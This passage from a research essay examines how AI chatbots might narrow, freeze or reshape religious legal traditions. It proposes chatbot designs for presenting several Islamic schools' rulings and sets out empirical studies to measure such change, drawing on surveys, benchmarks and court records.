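Razeghi's case for plurality comes largely from modern European philosophers, such as Hans-Georg Gadamer and Jacques Derrida, who held that a text's meaning stays open. A community that believes its reading is the correct one has no reason to share that view. It could still accept the second design, in which a chatbot, like SeekersGuidance, answers as a Hanafi would and mentions at the end that other schools differ.

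### Wrong rulings under the right names

All of these designs depend on models reporting each school's rulings correctly. In *IslamicMMLU*, models asked about one school sometimes gave another school's ruling, and a list of four schools' rulings gives them four chances to make that mistake. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model in that test, correctly answered 87 to 92 percent of the questions about each school. At that accuracy, all four rulings in a list would be correct about 64 percent of the time if its errors were independent, or 87 percent if they all fell on the same questions. Newer models probably do better, but a list will always contain an error at least as often as a single ruling for the school the model reports least accurately.

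Disagreement within a school is even harder to check. Atif and colleagues instructed models to mention it where it exists, but their reference answer for the Hanbalis on the absent prayer gives only Ahmad's main view. A model that followed the instruction and added his second view might have lost marks.

Adding reasons creates another risk, because a false reason can make a false ruling more convincing. Elbadry and colleagues examined 500 wrong answers and found that 11 or 12 percent involved fabricated evidence. One model's answer called a permissible transaction forbidden and cited a misworded report about the Prophet as support.

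For long-established rulings, developers can avoid most of these errors by having the model look up the answer. The Kuwaiti encyclopedia of fiqh that Atif and colleagues used sets out the four schools' positions topic by topic. Listing the positions together also gives users some chance to catch mistakes. A Hanafi who sees his own school misreported has reason to doubt what the list says about the other three, although a convert would not notice the error.

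### What the designs would change

Answers that present several schools' readings help most against narrowing. The convert who didn't know that the schools disagree would learn it from his first disputed question, and a minority reading could reach people who would never have opened a book that mentions it. The bare list and the side-by-side answer give everyone this exposure. The school-by-school design does little for variety within a school, but it keeps communities distinct, while an identical list in every town would tend to make them more alike. People can also know about a reading without practicing it, as the House of Shammai's recorded opinions show.

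None of the designs prevents AI from freezing a tradition. A list built from an encyclopedia describes the schools as they were when its editors finished. Razeghi warns of "value lock-in", in which early choices about sources become fixed and people come to treat them as the tradition itself. Dated entries would let editors add new rulings, but jurists have to issue those rulings first, and people who are satisfied with the list may bring fewer new cases to muftis.

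Listing several schools' readings also doesn't make up for the loss of teachers. A list can't distinguish the old man from the young man or train anyone to do so. A system run by a religious institution could at least pass difficult cases to a scholar, as the robots in Mecca can.

Presenting several schools' readings would also reshape traditions somewhat. Believers who grew up with such answers would be used to comparing schools, which was once mainly the work of scholars. Some might become better informed about their own school, and others might stop feeling that they belong to one.

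A chatbot should probably combine these designs. When the schools agree, it could say so. If the user follows a particular school, it could answer from that school and add a sentence on the others. For users who follow no school, it could give the main readings, with the reasons for each and its standing. When no jurist has ruled on a question, it should say so and suggest whom to ask.

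## Studies that could show whether traditions are changing

Most of the evidence so far comes from one-time tests or from experiments in subjects such as mathematics and programming. To find out whether a living tradition is changing, researchers have to follow it for years.

The five views make different predictions. If AI narrows a tradition, people will encounter or hold fewer readings, or the most common reading will become more dominant. If it freezes a tradition, jurists will issue fewer rulings on new questions. If it weakens transmission, fewer students will train with teachers, or they will learn less. If it reshapes a tradition, people will start to use readings or reasons that no school taught before. If traditions absorb AI, these changes will fade, and people who hold that view should say in advance how many years they would allow for this. Six kinds of study could test these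 predictions.

### Auditing every new model

The easiest study to run is to ask each new model the same questions. *IslamicMMLU* already has a public leaderboard for this. Anyone can submit a model's name and an access key, and the platform runs the whole test automatically and publishes the results.

The main measure would be how each school's share of a model's choices changes from one release to the next. With all 800 questions on school preference, a shift of more than about 4 percentage points would be unlikely to be chance, and with only 200 the threshold would be about 8 points. An auditor should also record how often rival developers' models give the same ruling on the same question, since they could do so every time even if each model's choices were split evenly among the schools.

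Growing agreement among models would support the view that AI narrows traditions, while lasting differences between them would count against it. So would models naming several schools without being asked, which only open-ended questions can detect. Answers to those questions could also reveal reshaping, for instance if models began to treat the absent funeral prayer as a matter of personal comfort.

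The main confounder is that later models may have trained on the test questions, so auditors need new questions that they keep private. Metzger and Phophichit offer their work on Buddhist scripture as a template for building tests from any classical text that has several expert translations. They had a model match two translations to the numbered segments of a third, and it found a counterpart for 94 percent of the segments. Auditors should also test the apps people use, which may add instructions or remember earlier conversations.

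An audit shows only what models offer. It could support the absorption view only indirectly, for example if models improved after religious bodies complained.

### Timing a dated change

The second study would start with a list of dated changes in teaching, such as the 2018 revision of the Catechism. Once a month, researchers would ask every major model a question about each change, 20 times with web search and 20 times without. They would count the days until at least 18 of the 20 answers report the new teaching.

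A delay that ends once models have a later training cutoff would suggest the cutoff problem, while a delay that lasts for years would suggest the weighting problem. Delays of a few days would be evidence against the idea that models freeze a tradition at an earlier date. But short delays would not show that the tradition is still producing rulings, so researchers should also count new rulings each year.

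Publicity is the main confounder, so researchers could compare each religious change with a change in secular law that received about as much coverage. If both changes took equally long to appear in models' answers, the delay would have little to do with religion.

Researchers also need to score answers carefully when adherents dispute what changed. For example, an answer that theologians disagree about Pope Leo's position on just war should get full marks.

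### Counting the authorities people cite

Daniel Copeland, head of research at Barna, a firm that surveys American Christians, worries that pastors who all rely on the same tools will converge on "the same quick, easy answers" (The Pathway's *Most pastors wary of AI interpreting Scripture, but still use technology* (2026)). Researchers could test this by counting the authorities that preachers, muftis, rabbis and judges cited before and after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

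Researchers can calculate an effective number of authorities in the same way as an effective number of readings. Suppose the preachers in a city cite ten commentators equally often, which gives an effective number of 10. If one commentator's share rises to 40 percent and the other nine divide the rest equally, the sum of the squared shares is 0.2 and the effective number falls to 5, although preachers still cite all ten.

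A drop like this after 2022, steeper than any earlier trend and largest among people who use AI, would support the narrowing view. A rise would count against it, and might mean AI was helping people find neglected authors. If the typical cited work gets a full year older every year, writers have stopped taking up anything new, which would suggest freezing. A sudden rise in citations of authors whom the school used to ignore would suggest reshaping. A drop that reversed within a few years would fit absorption.

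Researchers have already done similar work on court judgments. Lu and Chen, in *Motivated reasoning in the field*, studied how US appeals judges used earlier cases between 1891 and 2013. *Appealing to Large-Language-Model-as-Judge* (2026) has since used language models to create a database of the appeals courts' published opinions. The models matched human coders 85 to 90 percent of the time on key variables.

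*In the Beginning Was the Word*, from The Pew Charitable Trusts, describes a large collection of sermons that Pew Research Center gathered from American churches' websites. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (Bestvater, Chapekis and colleagues, 2026) covers a month of religious radio, with labels for format and topic. Sites such as IslamQA.org have many fatwas, and Bar-Ilan University in Israel has spent decades digitizing responsa, rabbis' written answers to questions of law.

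| Material | What a collection covers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| US appeals judgments | 440,000 published opinions, 1892–2025 | No trial courts |
| US sermons | Nearly 50,000 sermons from eight weeks in 2019 | Christian churches only |
| US religious radio | English-language broadcasts from July 2025 | Nothing from before ChatGPT |
| Fatwas | Large websites in Arabic, English and other languages | Editors choose which answers to publish |
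| Responsa | Many centuries of rabbinic answers | Many recent answers are private or unpublished |

Preachers often borrow from an author without naming him, which makes citations hard to count. Historians of the Reformation face the same problem. *Retrieving Patristic References and Modelling Topics in Bullinger's Reformation Correspondence* (2026) searches the letters of the Zurich reformer Heinrich Bullinger and his circle for references to early Christian writers. More than 13,000 letters survive, and the researchers compare them with the works of 52 Church Fathers, using Latin translations as well as the Greek where possible. A similar search could look for borrowings from Rashi in modern sermons.

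The main confounder is that the collections themselves change. Many churches began to post services online during the pandemic, so a comparison of 2019 with 2026 might mostly compare different preachers. Comparing the same preachers in both years would avoid this. Researchers should also draw equal numbers of citations from each period, because a smaller sample tends to contain fewer authors.

### How much AI is already in sermons and judgments

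That study would be more convincing if researchers knew which sermons and judgments AI had helped to write. Nobody seems to have published a sound estimate of AI use based on the texts themselves, and surveys of clergy give widely varying results.

In a phone poll of 1,003 Protestant pastors in September 2025, 10 percent said they used AI regularly and another 32 percent said they were experimenting with it (Christianity Daily's *3 in 5 Churchgoers Concerned About AI’s Impact on Christianity, Study Finds*). In an online Barna survey of 442 pastors three months later, 24 percent had used AI to draft or revise sermons, 36 percent had used it for biblical or theological research, and only 13 percent did not use it at all (Christian Today's *Many churches lack AI policies despite widespread support among pastors, study finds*). Another survey covered 594 pastors and church staff, and nearly two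 thirds of those who prepare sermons used AI in writing them (The Christian Post's *Majority of pastors using AI to prepare sermons*).

These figures differ partly because the surveys used different questions. A pastor who once asked ChatGPT for a better title might count as a user in one survey but not in another. Different kinds of pastor may also have responded to each survey.

The best figures for judges also come from a survey, which contacted 502 randomly chosen US federal judges in late 2025 and received 112 responses. Of those who responded, 61.6 percent used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 5.4 percent did so daily, according to LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* reports that 1.8 percent, or two judges, used AI to make decisions. Only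 six appeals judges responded, although appeals judges wrote all the opinions in the large database.

The use of AI in judgments tends to come to light through mistakes. Two federal judges withdrew opinions in 2025 that contained invented citations, one after an intern had used ChatGPT and the other after a law clerk had used Perplexity. The office that administers the federal courts told the Senate that it does not systematically track such incidents (The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025)). Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that in October 2026 an appeals court removed the judge whose clerk had used Perplexity from that case. One tracker cited in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) had recorded 1,345 incidents of fabricated citations by April 2026, 16 of them involving judges, but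 it would not include a judge who used AI and checked its citations.

Researchers can also estimate AI's share of a whole collection without deciding who wrote any one document. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) did this for reviews of scientific papers. The method starts from text that people certainly wrote and text that AI certainly wrote, and measures how often each word occurs in both. It then looks for the AI share, α, that makes the words in the new collection most probable. For each sentence, this probability is

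(1 − α) × *L*_H + α × *L*_A

where *L*_H is the probability of its words if a person wrote it and *L*_A the probability if AI did.

A simplified example with one word shows how the estimate can go wrong. Suppose "profound" occurs in 2 percent of sentences by human preachers, 6 percent of AI sentences and 3 percent of sentences in this year's sermons. The best estimate of α is then (3 − 2)/(6 − 2), or 25 percent. But if preachers in this denomination already used "profound" in 3 percent of their sentences in 2021, the estimate should be zero.

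Denominations differ in vocabulary. In sermons from 2019, Pew Research Center found one phrase of praise that people in historically black Protestant churches were eight times more likely to hear than people elsewhere. To account for similar differences in academic writing, *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) compares a single baseline for everyone with a separate baseline for each country and field. It also applies the method to papers from 2021, where any apparent AI use must be an error. A study of sermons would need both precautions.

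AI detectors can make large errors, even on legal filings. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* found signs of AI in more than a third of the 2026 complaints it examined from Santa Clara County, California, up from almost none in 2022. Yet one detector flagged from 10 to 98 percent of the same complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers calibrated their detectors with filings in which judges had found invented cases, and with filings from before ChatGPT. There is no equivalent list of sermons known to have been written with AI, but a denomination could ask volunteers to write some sermons with AI and some without, and use those for calibration.

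### A trial with three groups of learners

Experiments avoid most of these problems. Suppose a religious college randomly assigns classes of beginners to a teacher, a model that gives one answer, or a model that gives several schools' readings. Both kinds of model have some support. According to The Pathway, 60 percent of pastors in Barna's surveys wanted AI to explain the major interpretations of a contested passage without choosing among them, and 26 percent of practicing Christians trusted it to choose the best one.

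After a term, every learner takes a test on disputed questions, without help. Researchers measure how many of the four Sunni schools' readings the learner can state and explain on a typical question. Graders should not know which group a learner was in.

Suppose learners are scored on how many schools' readings they can explain, and the standard deviation is one school, so that most score within one school of the average. A difference of 0.3 standard deviations might then mean that one group averages 1.8 schools and another 1.5. By a common rule of thumb, a study needs 16/*d*² learners in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the 5 percent significance level. For a difference of 0.3, that is about 178 learners per group.

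This assumes that learners are independent, but 20 students in one class share a teacher and talk to each other. If the correlation between classmates' scores is 0.1, each group needs 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1, or 2.9, times as many learners, which is about 516. That means 26 classes per group and about 1,560 learners in all. Classes of 10 would reduce the number of learners to about 338 per group but require 34 classes per group. Ideally each class would have its own teacher, because if one gifted teacher taught half of the classes, the results would mostly reflect his teaching.

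Comparing three groups with each other also takes three tests, which makes it more likely that at least one will show a difference by chance. A strict correction for this would raise the sample size from 516 to about 675 per group.

If both AI groups did worse than the teacher's students, that would support the view that AI weakens transmission. If only the single-answer group did worse, that would suggest that narrowing comes from that design rather than from AI in general. Similar scores in all three groups would count against both views, although a trial of this size could easily miss a difference of 0.1.

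The trial could also test whether AI reshapes or freezes the tradition. Learners could explain how they would choose among the readings, and answers based mainly on convenience would suggest reshaping. They could also consider a case on which no jurist has ruled. If the AI groups more often repeated an old ruling without noticing what was new in the case, that would lend some support to freezing. A second test a year later, after everyone had returned to ordinary classes, would show whether any differences had faded.

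The main confounder is that students in the teacher's group may use a chatbot at home. Many participants in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies used one against instructions. If a quarter of the teacher's group did so, and learned no more than the AI groups, a true difference of 0.3 would shrink to 0.225. The trial would then need about 917 learners per group instead of 516.

The outcome also favors the multi-school model, which teaches what the test measures, whereas a good Hanafi teacher might spend the whole term on Hanafi reasoning. The test should therefore include a task in which two people ask the same question but need different answers, as the old man and the young man did.

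### Launches, bans and outages

Instead of running a term-long trial, researchers could study what changed when people gained or lost access to a chatbot on a known date. Italians lost access to ChatGPT for about four weeks in April 2023 after the country's data protection authority intervened. If an Italian website where priests answer questions kept weekly records, researchers could compare them with those of a similar site in Spain, where ChatGPT still worked.

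Suppose the Italian site went from 1,000 questions a week to 1,080 during the ban, while the Spanish one went from 1,000 to 1,050. Easter fell in the same month and probably brought extra questions in both countries, so the estimated effect of the ban is the difference between the two increases, 30 questions a week. A larger increase in Italy would show that some people had been asking ChatGPT instead of a priest, as the transmission view predicts. If Italy had no larger increase, that would count against the view, at least for 2023, when far fewer people used AI.

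A four-week ban is too short to change what people believe. To test for narrowing, freezing or reshaping, researchers would need to compare regions or language communities that received a good chatbot years apart, and see whether sermons or rulings changed first in the early group. If that group changed and then recovered, the result would support the view that traditions absorb the influence of AI.

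The main confounder is that launches and bans of AI tools coincide with other events. QuranGPT, for example, launched on the first day of Ramadan, when Muslims have more religious questions anyway. Companies also launch products where they expect demand, and people can get around bans. Random assignment solves the confounding problem. In the experiment on Irish judges, researchers randomly chose half of their Wikipedia articles to hold back. A developer that wanted to introduce answers covering several schools could similarly start in randomly chosen cities.

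Comparing different kinds of question can also help show whether AI caused a change. Anand Shah and Joshua Levy found that people without lawyers brought 16.8 percent of non-prisoner civil cases in US federal courts in fiscal 2025, compared with a long-run average of 11 percent (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Apparent Surge in Self-Represented Litigation Using AI*, 2026). The increase was in types of case that need formulaic documents, not in complex ones. This is what we would expect if AI were the cause, though it doesn't rule out other causes. Similarly, a fatwa office could check whether it received fewer routine questions about fasting after an AI tool launched, but no fewer complicated inheritance cases.

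### Questions and enrolment

The last study uses records that many institutions already keep of how many questions people bring to muftis, rabbis and priests, how many students enrol with a teacher, and how many earn a licence. If the transmission view is right, the number of routine questions will fall first, and enrolment will fall some years later.

A fall in questions would not by itself mean that a tradition was freezing. Suppose an office's yearly total fell from 10,000 questions to 6,000, while the number without precedent rose from 200 to 220. Its jurists would have slightly more new problems to rule on, even though its students would see far fewer ordinary cases. Offices should therefore record how many questions arrive and whether each one is new. They could also note the reasons people give. If more people began asking for whichever school's ruling suited them best, that would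 suggest the tradition was being reshaped.

The number of questions might also rise. In the courts that Shah and Levy studied, AI seems to have given judges more work. In 2025, filings and other docket entries in the first six months of self-represented cases were 158 percent above their pre-AI average. Likewise, a believer who had discussed a problem with a chatbot might write to a mufti for the first time, perhaps with a long letter that the chatbot drafted. This would count against the transmission view and for absorption if people still treated the mufti's answer as the one that mattered.

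The main difficulty is separating the effect of AI from everything else that affects religious life. Enrolment in a seminary can fall because families have fewer children or because jobs elsewhere pay better. If enrolment had been falling by 3 percent a year since 2010, the decline would point to AI only if it sped up after 2022 and seminaries in places with little AI use didn't show the same change.

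### What to record now

Researchers can recover some baselines later. Judgments and printed responsa from 2015 will still be available in 2040. Sermons are more likely to be lost, because churches delete old recordings and redesign their websites.

Other baselines are already disappearing. Only 13 percent of the pastors in Barna's survey, about 57 people, did not use AI, and they may be unusual in other ways. It is probably most urgent to survey ordinary believers, including those who have never asked a chatbot about religion. Researchers could ask them which school they follow, what they think it holds on a few disputed points, whether they know that other schools disagree, and whom they last asked. They should survey the same people again every few years.

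Minority readings taught mainly by word of mouth come next, because no archive will preserve them. Someone has to record who teaches each reading and to how many students. Question offices should save their logs from before 2023, with names removed. Auditors should also keep the full answers of today's models, because developers withdraw old versions.

### Development or loss

None of these studies can show whether a change is good for a tradition. When Ashraf Ali Thanawi argued that Hanafis could follow the Maliki rule on divorce, a count would have shown a Hanafi reading becoming less common and two schools becoming more alike, but many Hanafis thought their own school was solving a problem by recognized means. Orthodox Jews who began to eat more matzah could see the change as greater faithfulness to the texts or as the loss of what their parents had taught them.

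Researchers can disagree about whether a tradition is changing as soon as they count its readings, because they have to decide whether two rulings are the same reading. The Malaysian pandemic fatwa is evidence that the tradition is developing if they count it as a new reading, but not if they count it as an old Shafi'i rule applied to a new case.

Researchers could ask a panel from each school to judge a sample of changes, without saying whether AI had any part in them. Each panel would say whether a change was a legitimate development, a mistake or nothing new. Averaging the verdicts would hide disagreements between schools, so if Hanafi jurists approved a ruling that the Ahl al-Hadith rejected, the study should report both judgments and the reasons for them.
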